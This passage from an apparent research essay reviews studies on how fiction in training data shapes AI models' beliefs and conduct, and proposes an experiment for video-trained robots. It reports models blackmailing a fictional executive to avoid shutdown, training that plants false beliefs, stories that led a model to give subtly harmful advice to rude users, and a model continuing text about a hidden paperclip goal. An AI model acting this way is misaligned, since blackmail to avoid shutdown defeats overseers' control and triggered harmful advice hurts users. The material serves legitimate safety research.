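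One objection is that a model might resist being shut down because it has a task to finish, not because it is imitating a computer from a film. In the reasoning that Anthropic published, a model with the goal of serving American interests argues that it cannot serve them once it has been shut down, so it should use the affair. Anyone with almost any goal could reach the same conclusion without having seen a film.

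Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, ran the same blackmail scenario on models from the Chinese Qwen family, and their results partly support each side. Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed Kyle in 121 of 240 runs of the standard version, which gave it no goal, so the model did not need an explicit goal to blackmail him. But in a further-trained version of the model, telling it to put results ahead of ethics roughly doubled the rate, from 11 to 23 runs out of 60, while three other goals did not raise it.

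The smaller Qwen3-8B blackmailed him in only one of 400 runs. It was presumably trained on many stories about dangerous computers too, so such training is not enough to produce blackmail. A weaker model may not infer that the affair gives it leverage. The two Qwen models also come from different generations, and their training data may differ.

The account also suggests that the tests may overstate the danger in ordinary use. A model that blackmails Kyle because the emails read like the opening of a thriller might behave better in an office where nothing so dramatic is happening. The rates would still matter for the rare real situations that do resemble a thriller.

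### What novels add to a model

Anthropic's stories had AI characters, but most fiction that models are trained on is about people. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) tested what such fiction contributes by training two versions of BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained one on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels, many of them romance and fantasy.

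The model trained on novels was slightly worse at filling in hidden words on Wikipedia, getting 63% right against the comparison model's 65%. It was still better at a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she", "know", "want" and "could", which help to keep track of who somebody is and what they might do. It was worse at names such as Michelle.

On novels that neither model had read, it got 66% of the hidden words right and the Wikipedia model got 54%. Its average error, in the logarithmic units that researchers use for this, was 1.66 against 2.38. The ratio between the probabilities that the two models gave to the correct word was therefore, on a geometric average,

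$$e^{2.38 - 1.66} \approx 2.05$$

Novels thus doubled the probability of the right word. The passages that benefited most all had more than one character, and often one was guessing what another intended. In one passage, a woman in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and infers that he wants to argue. Most of these passages were also turning points, such as a fight, a confession or a sex scene.

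This is good evidence that a model learns something about people from fiction that it doesn't learn from an encyclopedia. But BERT is small and old, and the experiment measured its word predictions because it had no conduct to measure. It could have learned from a romance how a jealous man behaves without becoming any more likely to behave that way itself.

### Does it matter who says so?

A model that learns about people from novels would ideally keep track of which material was fiction. If it judged documents by their source, it might discount fiction as a careful reader does. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used false facts to test how much a document's apparent source matters. For each fact, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 40,000 machine-written documents that treated it as true. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F, which is 100 degrees too hot. The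 trained model used that temperature when it wrote code for an oven, and it mostly kept to such claims even after a warning that its training had included something false.

The researchers then rewrote the documents in several ways. One version attributed the claim to real, well-known people and institutions, another attributed it to plausible invented ones, and a third named nobody. The model accepted the false facts about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened its belief on some tests, but the rewriting also made the documents vaguer. It mattered more that the documents were consistent with one another and stated the claim directly.

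None of the versions presented the claim as part of a story, so the experiment tested the effect of a source's standing, not of the label "fiction". It also tested only facts, and Slocum and colleagues point out that the result might differ for norms. Still, the result resembles Green and Brock's finding that readers' beliefs shifted about as much whether they thought a story was fact or fiction.

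The content of the claim made more difference. The model was much less firm about claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. It used this false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. Plausibility also matters for human readers, who rely less on errors from fantastic stories than on errors from ordinary ones.

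### When invented things start to seem real

Training a model on invented documents can also change its answers about things the documents never mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call this side effect reality drift in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They trained Qwen3-14B on machine-written reports, company messages and news articles that described an AI with some quirk, such as promoting itself. Before and after the training, they asked the model whether various things were real or fictional. The probability it assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. For the Tyrell Corporation, which makes the androids in *Blade Runner*, the probability rose from 3% to 53%.

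The drift depended on the stage of training. The researchers had trained a finished model, which had already been through post-training. When they instead trained the version from before post-training and added the resulting parameter changes to the finished model, it assigned Harry Potter a 25% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation 18%. Much of the drift therefore seems to come from training the finished model directly. Fiction in ordinary pretraining data may do less of this damage, because post-training comes afterwards.

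The researchers also reduced the problem by putting a short tag at the start of every invented document, so that the model could connect what it learned with the tag. The average chance the model gave to well-known fictional things fell from 52% to 26%, and for things the researchers had made up, it fell from 59% to 28%. The tag works like the caption in the earlier example of police dramas. However, it also weakened the quirk that the researchers were trying to teach.

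Sutradhar and Roger repeated the measurement on Qwen3-8B, using 25 versions of the model that had each learned one false fact. For each thing $e$, they worked out

$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

from the probabilities that the model gave to the two words. They took the average of $p(e)$ over 24 real things and subtracted the average over 24 unreal ones, so a score of 1 is a perfect separation and 0 is none.

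| Model | Real against famous fiction | Real against newly invented |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Trained on one false fact | 0.925 | 0.620 |
| Trained with each fact stated before the document | 0.985 | 0.842 |

The models still knew that Hogwarts was fictional. They had much more trouble with inventions that they could not have read about, such as a mineral called orrenite. Their confidence in real things didn't fall. The average for the invented things rose from 0.008 to 0.343, which accounts for the whole loss:

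$$0.963 - 0.343 = 0.620$$

The last row of the table comes from a single model that Sutradhar and Roger trained on about a thousand facts. Each document came after a marked statement of its false fact, and the model kept much more of its ability to tell what is real. This is a second sign that a cue in the training data can limit the damage.

Famous fiction did far worse in Nutter and colleagues' experiment than in this one. Their experiment used a larger model and quite different documents, and either could explain the gap. The size of the drift evidently depends on the details of the training, so neither set of figures can predict the drift in a model trained on a library of novels.

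Familiar fiction also does less harm than newly invented material when both appear only in the prompt. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) gave 21 language models a hundred statements to take as background, then asked whether various true statements were correct. Some of the background statements came from well-known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, is in the Pacific Ocean. Others were about places the researchers had invented. The invented places generally disrupted the models' judgement more, often leading them to retract more than half of the true statements they had accepted before.

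A model presumably classifies SpongeBob's home as fictional because so many texts discuss it as fiction. It lacks that evidence for a minor character in an obscure novel. These experiments all measured models' answers about whether something is real, and none tested if being uncertain about Harry Potter changes a model's behavior.

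## Which findings about viewers carry over to video-trained agents

A finding about viewers carries over to a video-trained agent only if something in the agent has the same effect as the mechanism that produces the finding in people. Some of these mechanisms have a close counterpart in a model, but no one has found a counterpart for others, such as the wish to fit in with one's neighbours.

### Distorted frequencies

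The effect most likely to carry over is misjudging how common things are, and it should be larger in models than in people. Viewers overestimate how common something is when television shows it often, because examples come to mind easily, but they can discount those examples when prompted. Training distorts a model's estimates more directly, by pushing it to reproduce the frequencies in its footage, and a reminder can't correct them if the model never had the information to tell drama from real life.

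Viewers also have evidence from their own lives. Someone who watches four hours of television a day still spends perhaps twelve waking hours away from it, and rarely sees anyone draw a gun in that time. A pretrained model has only its training data. This hardly matters for pouring water, because there is plenty of real footage of it. The distortion should be worst for events that films often show and people seldom record, such as interrogations and deathbeds.

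The correlation of 0.107 between television viewing and beliefs is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a model, because even heavy viewers have experiences outside television.

Viewers choose their own programmes, whereas developers choose a model's footage. Experiments on models therefore avoid the self-selection that can confound studies of viewers. But every robot that runs the same model also gets the same skew from that footage, so the robots' mistakes will not cancel out the way different viewers' mistakes partly may.

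The skew could also reach robots that were not themselves trained on film. Mei and colleagues describe how robotics teams use video models to generate demonstrations for training a policy and to test a policy without a physical robot. If the video model shows people storming out of rooms too often, the error could affect both the training and the test, so the test would not reveal it.

### Copied conduct

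A model has rough counterparts to attention, memory and reproduction, three of Bandura's four processes. Training software feeds it every clip, interesting or not. The model's parameters store what it learns, and robot recordings can teach it the movements. The fourth process is motivation, and the model has none of its own at this stage. An instruction, a reward or simply a tendency to continue in the likeliest way takes its place.

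Some findings about aggression should therefore not carry over. Violent films excite viewers, but this excitement has no known counterpart in a model. Training on scenes where a villain is punished also shouldn't make a pretrained model less likely to copy him. The punishment could matter later, if a planning program searches the model's predictions for a good outcome and counts an arrest as a bad one.

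*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives some reason to think that a model that learns from fiction how to shove people might also do it. The researchers further trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking turns rude, and the helper stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. Another model then played a user who asked GPT-4.1 about situations that were not in the stories. GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

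This looks much like a script in Huesmann's sense, since an insult triggers a stored sequence that otherwise stays unused. A child who disapproves of a script may not act it out, and training GPT-4.1 to be helpful and harmless might have blocked the script in the same way, but the training failed to do so in about one conversation in six.

The stories came after post-training, though, and made up all of the extra training data, whereas real training mixes stories with much other data. *Story Imprinting* also tested such mixtures. Simple triggered habits survived when the researchers added ordinary chats, but a related effect became much weaker in data that resembled pretraining data. A video-trained agent would probably copy what it watches less often than a child does, and would be most likely to do so in situations that resemble a familiar scene and that post-training did not cover.

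### Whom a model takes after

The Chicago and Brazilian studies suggest that viewers learn more from characters they identify with or resemble, but it is less obvious which characters resemble a video-trained model.

An agent may learn from fictional machines. Post-training teaches a language model that the character it plays is an AI, so Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, expect that character to draw on the AIs in the model's data, including HAL and the Terminator. In one example they describe, someone began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a half-sentence about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. This is a stock example from stories of AI takeover, and post-training is very unlikely to have encouraged it. The response is good evidence that the model knows the stereotype but weak evidence that it would act on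 it, because the half-sentence already implied that the model had a secret goal.

*Story Imprinting* suggests that a model's imitation of fictional characters depends more on whether they share its personality than on whether they are machines. The researchers gave human characters a harmless quirk. When someone told them not to do something, helpful characters began talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. A second set of stories swapped the two. After training, the language model Kimi-K2.6 showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of ordinary conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. When the researchers instructed the model to be dismissive, the preference reversed. The model had therefore learned both quirks and mostly used the one that suited its current character. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs had no significantly greater influence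 than stories about people.

A model can also imitate characters because of a resemblance that nobody intended. In another experiment, the stories differed only in whether objects such as mugs and sweatshirts linked the helper to an elite university or a less famous one. OpenAI presumably never trained GPT-4.1 to think of itself as a Yale graduate, but the model adopted the elite helpers' quirk 49.6% of the time and the other helpers' quirk 21.7% of the time.

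If this holds for video, heroes who break the rules may be a bigger worry than villains such as killer robots. A household robot that post-training has made calm, capable and polite would act like calm, capable characters, and in crime drama these include the detective who shoves a suspect for a good cause.

A robot's policy may not have a character in this sense. Post-training gives a language model an assistant to play, but a policy may learn only to turn camera images into movements. For such a policy, resemblance might depend on bodies and viewpoint. A pair of hands filmed from above is closer to what the robot's camera records in use than an actor filmed from across a room. An hour of first-person footage might therefore influence the robot's actions more than an hour of film, though nobody appears to have tested this.

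### Fiction with a label on it

The label "fiction" does little to keep human readers from believing what a story says. A model doesn't become absorbed in a plot or forget after two weeks where it read something, and it can learn separately how often things happen in labelled drama and in real footage. A reliable label should therefore correct a model's estimates better than a person's.

The evidence conflicts on whether labeling fiction as fiction limits what it teaches about conduct. Marks and colleagues point out that a child praised for bullying learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. Similarly, training a language model to write insecure code can make it harmful in unrelated ways, but this largely stops if the training prompts ask for insecure code. The same code then no longer implies that its writer is malicious. By this reasoning,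 a film labeled as fiction should teach a model little about how to behave.

But the stories in *Story Imprinting* were labeled too, since each training example in the main experiments paired a user's request for a story with the story the model supplied. Writing about a saboteur on request doesn't make the writer a saboteur, so the persona account gives little reason to expect the model to change, but it did. The researchers suggest that the model responds to some internal similarity between the situation in the story and the one in the chat.

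The prompts also differed in that the request for insecure code named the bad behaviour, while the request for a story did not mention sabotage. Students who watched history films likewise benefited only from specific warnings. A caption reading "police drama" might therefore correct a model's estimates without changing its conduct, whereas "a detective illegally assaults a suspect" might affect both. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

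### Norms without neighbours

The Rwandan radio drama seems to have worked by changing what listeners thought their neighbours accepted. A model can also learn norms, as predictions about what people do and approve of. But a pretrained model has no neighbours to please, so it should not show any effect that depends on a wish to belong. In post-training, human approval can shape what the model does, but that approval comes from the people who rate its answers, not from characters in a film.

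It is also unclear how well a model that learns from video alone can recognise approval, which actors often convey with a look or a pause. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) showed 245 people three-second clips of pairs of people, three clips at a time, and asked which was the odd one out. They then tested whether video models grouped the clips the same way. A small version of V-JEPA 2.1 explained 5.8% of the variation in how similar people found the clips, while a language model given only one-sentence captions explained 13.4%. Because people's own answers were inconsistent, the most a model could be expected to explain was about 21.3%. Further training on people's judgments raised the video model's score to 16.5%.

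So the clips contained social information that the model had not learned to use by predicting video. The test concerned similarity, not norms, and three-second clips are too short to show most reactions. Still, such a model may be much better at learning what a shove looks like than at learning whether the onlookers minded.

Language makes attitudes easier to pick up. *Story Imprinting* includes stories in which a helper gives good advice on spreadsheets while the narrator describes body language that hints at pleasure or dislike. Kimi-K2.6 then had to choose between spreadsheet tasks and giving emotional support. It chose spreadsheets 66% of the time after stories that hinted at pleasure, 16% after stories that hinted at dislike and 43% after neutral ones. The preference also spread to logic puzzles, which the stories never mentioned, so it is closer to a change in values than a quirk about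 bees is.

In those stories, however, the narrator had already described the body language in words. Films should therefore have little effect on the norms of an agent that learns only from video, and more effect on those of an agent that learns from video and language together, as many robot systems now do.

### What watching leaves out

Young children often learn less from a screen than from a person in the room, which psychologists call the video deficit. In *Learning from video*, Strouse and Samson (2021) pooled 122 effect sizes from 59 reports on children up to age six and found an average gap of about half a standard deviation, though they warn that publication bias may have inflated it. Whether the video was live or recorded made no difference. The gap was smaller in older children, and Sparks (2020) reports in *How Can Video Lessons Affect Learning for the Youngest Students?* that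 it shrank by about half after age three.

*2-Year-Olds Learning From 2D Media With and Without Parental Support* reports a gap of 0.58 standard deviations between live and video learning in studies of imitation alone. In its own experiment, two-year-olds copied less from a tablet, even with a parent's help, than other children did from a live adult, although the tablet showed each task three times and the adult only twice. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, older children also copied an adult's unnecessary actions more often when they saw them live than on video. But the deficit is not universal, since Bandura's filmed attack on the doll produced at least as much aggression as the live one.

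Strouse told Sparks that part of the difficulty of learning from video is understanding how something on a screen applies to the real world. A robot should have less trouble with this because it also sees the real world through a camera. Its difficulty is that watching often doesn't reveal what causes what.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a policy that learns to drive by imitating recordings of a human driver. The recordings show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking almost perfectly, the policy learns to brake when the light is on. When the policy drives, no human is braking, so the light stays off and the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. If the dashboard were covered in the recordings, the policy would have to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

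Extra information can make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game that compared a policy given a record of the car's recent path with one that had no such record. The policy with the record predicted the expert's driving better, but when it drove by itself, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Films add a hidden cause of their own, which is the script. Suppose that the plot needs a confession in half of all interrogation scenes and that suspects confess only in those. Writers include a shove in 80% of the scenes that need a confession and in 10% of the rest. With these invented figures, a model that watches the scenes learns

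$$P(\text{confession} \mid \text{shove}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 89\%$$

Adding a shove to a randomly chosen scene would nevertheless leave the chance of a confession unchanged:

$$P(\text{confession} \mid do(\text{shove})) = 50\%$$

Here $do$ marks an act imposed from outside. A planning program that searched the model's predictions for a way to get a confession would choose the shove, although shoving doesn't cause confessions even in the world of the films.

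In a related mistake, an agent treats its own choices as evidence about the world. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, imagine two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box has the prize always opens that one. A model that learns from recordings of the expert will correctly predict a prize whichever box the expert opens. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then treats its choice as evidence of where the prize is. It therefore predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

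A film hero who guesses which wire to cut usually guesses right, because the writer knows the answer. An agent that imitates heroes could therefore learn to trust its own guesses too much. Ortega and colleagues show that a model imitating an expert avoids this error if it treats its own actions as interventions, rather than as evidence of what the expert knew. The error also doesn't arise if the model can see everything the expert knew, but a film rarely shows what the writer knew.

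De Haan and colleagues' remedy also requires some interaction. Each of $n$ inputs to a policy may or may not be a real cause of the expert's actions, which gives $2^n$ possibilities. Their method trains one network to cover all of them, then narrows them down by letting the policy act or by asking the expert what to do. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) explains that passive data can reveal causes only under certain conditions, including knowledge of how the variables are connected. Imitation learning researchers are still working on the problem. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses records of where people look to direct a policy's attention to what matters.

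### Learning to experiment by watching

Passive training can still teach an agent to run its own experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, built a simple world of five variables, A to E, whose connections changed in every round. An expert first altered each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to maximize one of the variables. The agent learned only by imitating recordings of the expert. In those recordings D never influenced E, but in the test D was the strongest influence on E. The agent ran the experiments, discovered the new connection and scored close to the maximum.

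This doesn't contradict the driving results. The recordings showed someone intervening and what happened next, and the agent could run its own experiments during the test. The driving policy had no chance to check whether the light mattered.

Explanations also helped. In another task, the objects that earned a reward stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the agent could not tell which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape or texture later chose objects by whichever feature their explanations had mentioned. Lampinen and colleagues caution that their worlds were small and that active learning can still be much more effective.

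The kind of footage therefore matters for an agent that learns from video. A recording of someone trying three keys in a lock shows real interventions with real results. A thriller also shows people trying things, but the writers decide what works. An agent could learn from the thriller that people test their ideas, but be wrong about which ideas succeed.

People benefit from acting too, even when watching gives them the same evidence. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, asked 306 adults to work out which of four objects switched on a machine. In the harder version, the machine needed two particular objects at once. Of the people who chose their own tests, 69% identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched the same tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and 12% of them succeeded.

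Samiei and colleagues also let language models choose tests. GPT-5 worked out both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 harder trials, while the human experimenters did so in 34 of 51. A model that starts with passive prediction can evidently become good at experiments, but GPT-5 also had post-training, so this doesn't show that prediction alone was enough.

### A direct test

To find out how fiction affects a video-trained agent, researchers would have to vary the share of fiction in the training footage and hold the rest constant. They could assemble collections of equal length in which fiction makes up 0%, 2%, 20% or 80% of the footage. The 2% share is worth including because fewer than 2% of the stories were enough to change GPT-4.1. The fictional and real clips should match in setting, activity, length and picture quality, which is feasible for family meals and offices but hard for interrogations.

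Each collection would come in three versions: without labels, with correct labels for fiction and real footage, and with the same labels in random order. That makes twelve pretrained models. The researchers would turn each into a robot policy with the same small set of recordings, and score it before and after post-training in good conduct. For any score $y$, the effect of the share of fiction $F$ is then

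$$\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta F} = \beta_F + \beta_{FL}L + \beta_{FP}P + \beta_{FLP}LP$$

where $L$ is 1 for correct labels and 0 for none, and $P$ is 1 after post-training and 0 before it. $\beta_F$ is the effect of fiction with neither safeguard. If fiction raises the score, a negative $\beta_{FL}$ means that labels reduce the effect, and a negative $\beta_{FP}$ means that post-training does. $\beta_{FLP}$ captures whether the two work differently together. The formula assumes a straight line, which is reasonable for unlabelled frequencies but may not be for conduct, so the researchers should also compare the four shares directly.

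They would need three separate scores:

- **Estimates:** The model continues an ordinary scene a thousand times, and the researchers count events such as quarrels and falls. They compare the counts with base rates from cameras that ran continuously in volunteers' homes.
- **Predictions of others:** The model sees the start of a real clip from outside the training data, and the researchers measure how much probability it gives to what the person actually did next.
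- **The agent's own acts:** The robot does chores that would go faster if it broke a norm, for instance by taking a plate from someone who is still eating. Nothing tells it that anyone is testing its manners.

The last score needs many trials because bad acts may be rare. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 2% at the usual standard of significance, the researchers would need about

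$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.98)}{(0.02 - 0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

trials for each model, most of them necessarily in simulation. They would also have to repeat the pretraining several times with different random starting points, since more trials on one model cannot show whether another training run would have turned out differently.

| Result as fiction increases | What it would mean |
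|---|---|
| Only the estimates get worse | The model has a cultivation effect, which developers could correct by reweighting clips |
| Predictions of real people also get worse | The robot may misjudge people and get in their way, even if its own manners are good |
| The robot breaks more norms, but only before post-training | The model learns bad conduct from fiction, and post-training suppresses it in the situations tested |
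| The robot still breaks more norms after post-training | The share of fiction is a safety concern in its own right |
| Correct labels remove the effect and random ones don't | Developers should keep the titles and captions that they now discard |
| Nothing changes | Fiction has little effect, or the test is too weak to detect one |

To help explain a positive result, the researchers could assemble another collection of fictional clips in which quarrels, falls and other events were as common as in the real footage. If the robot still behaved worse, something other than frequency would have to be the cause, such as which characters do these things and whether they get away with them.

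To help interpret a result of no change, the researchers could plant a harmless habit in the films, as *Story Imprinting* did with bees and crows. Helpful characters might tap the table twice before handing something over, and villains three times. If the robot never taps the table, its good manners are little evidence of whether it can learn conduct from film. If it taps twice, it is copying the helpful characters, and giving human and robot characters different habits would show whether it copies the robots. A laboratory could run this part first, because it only requires further training of an existing video model on several thousand generated clips.
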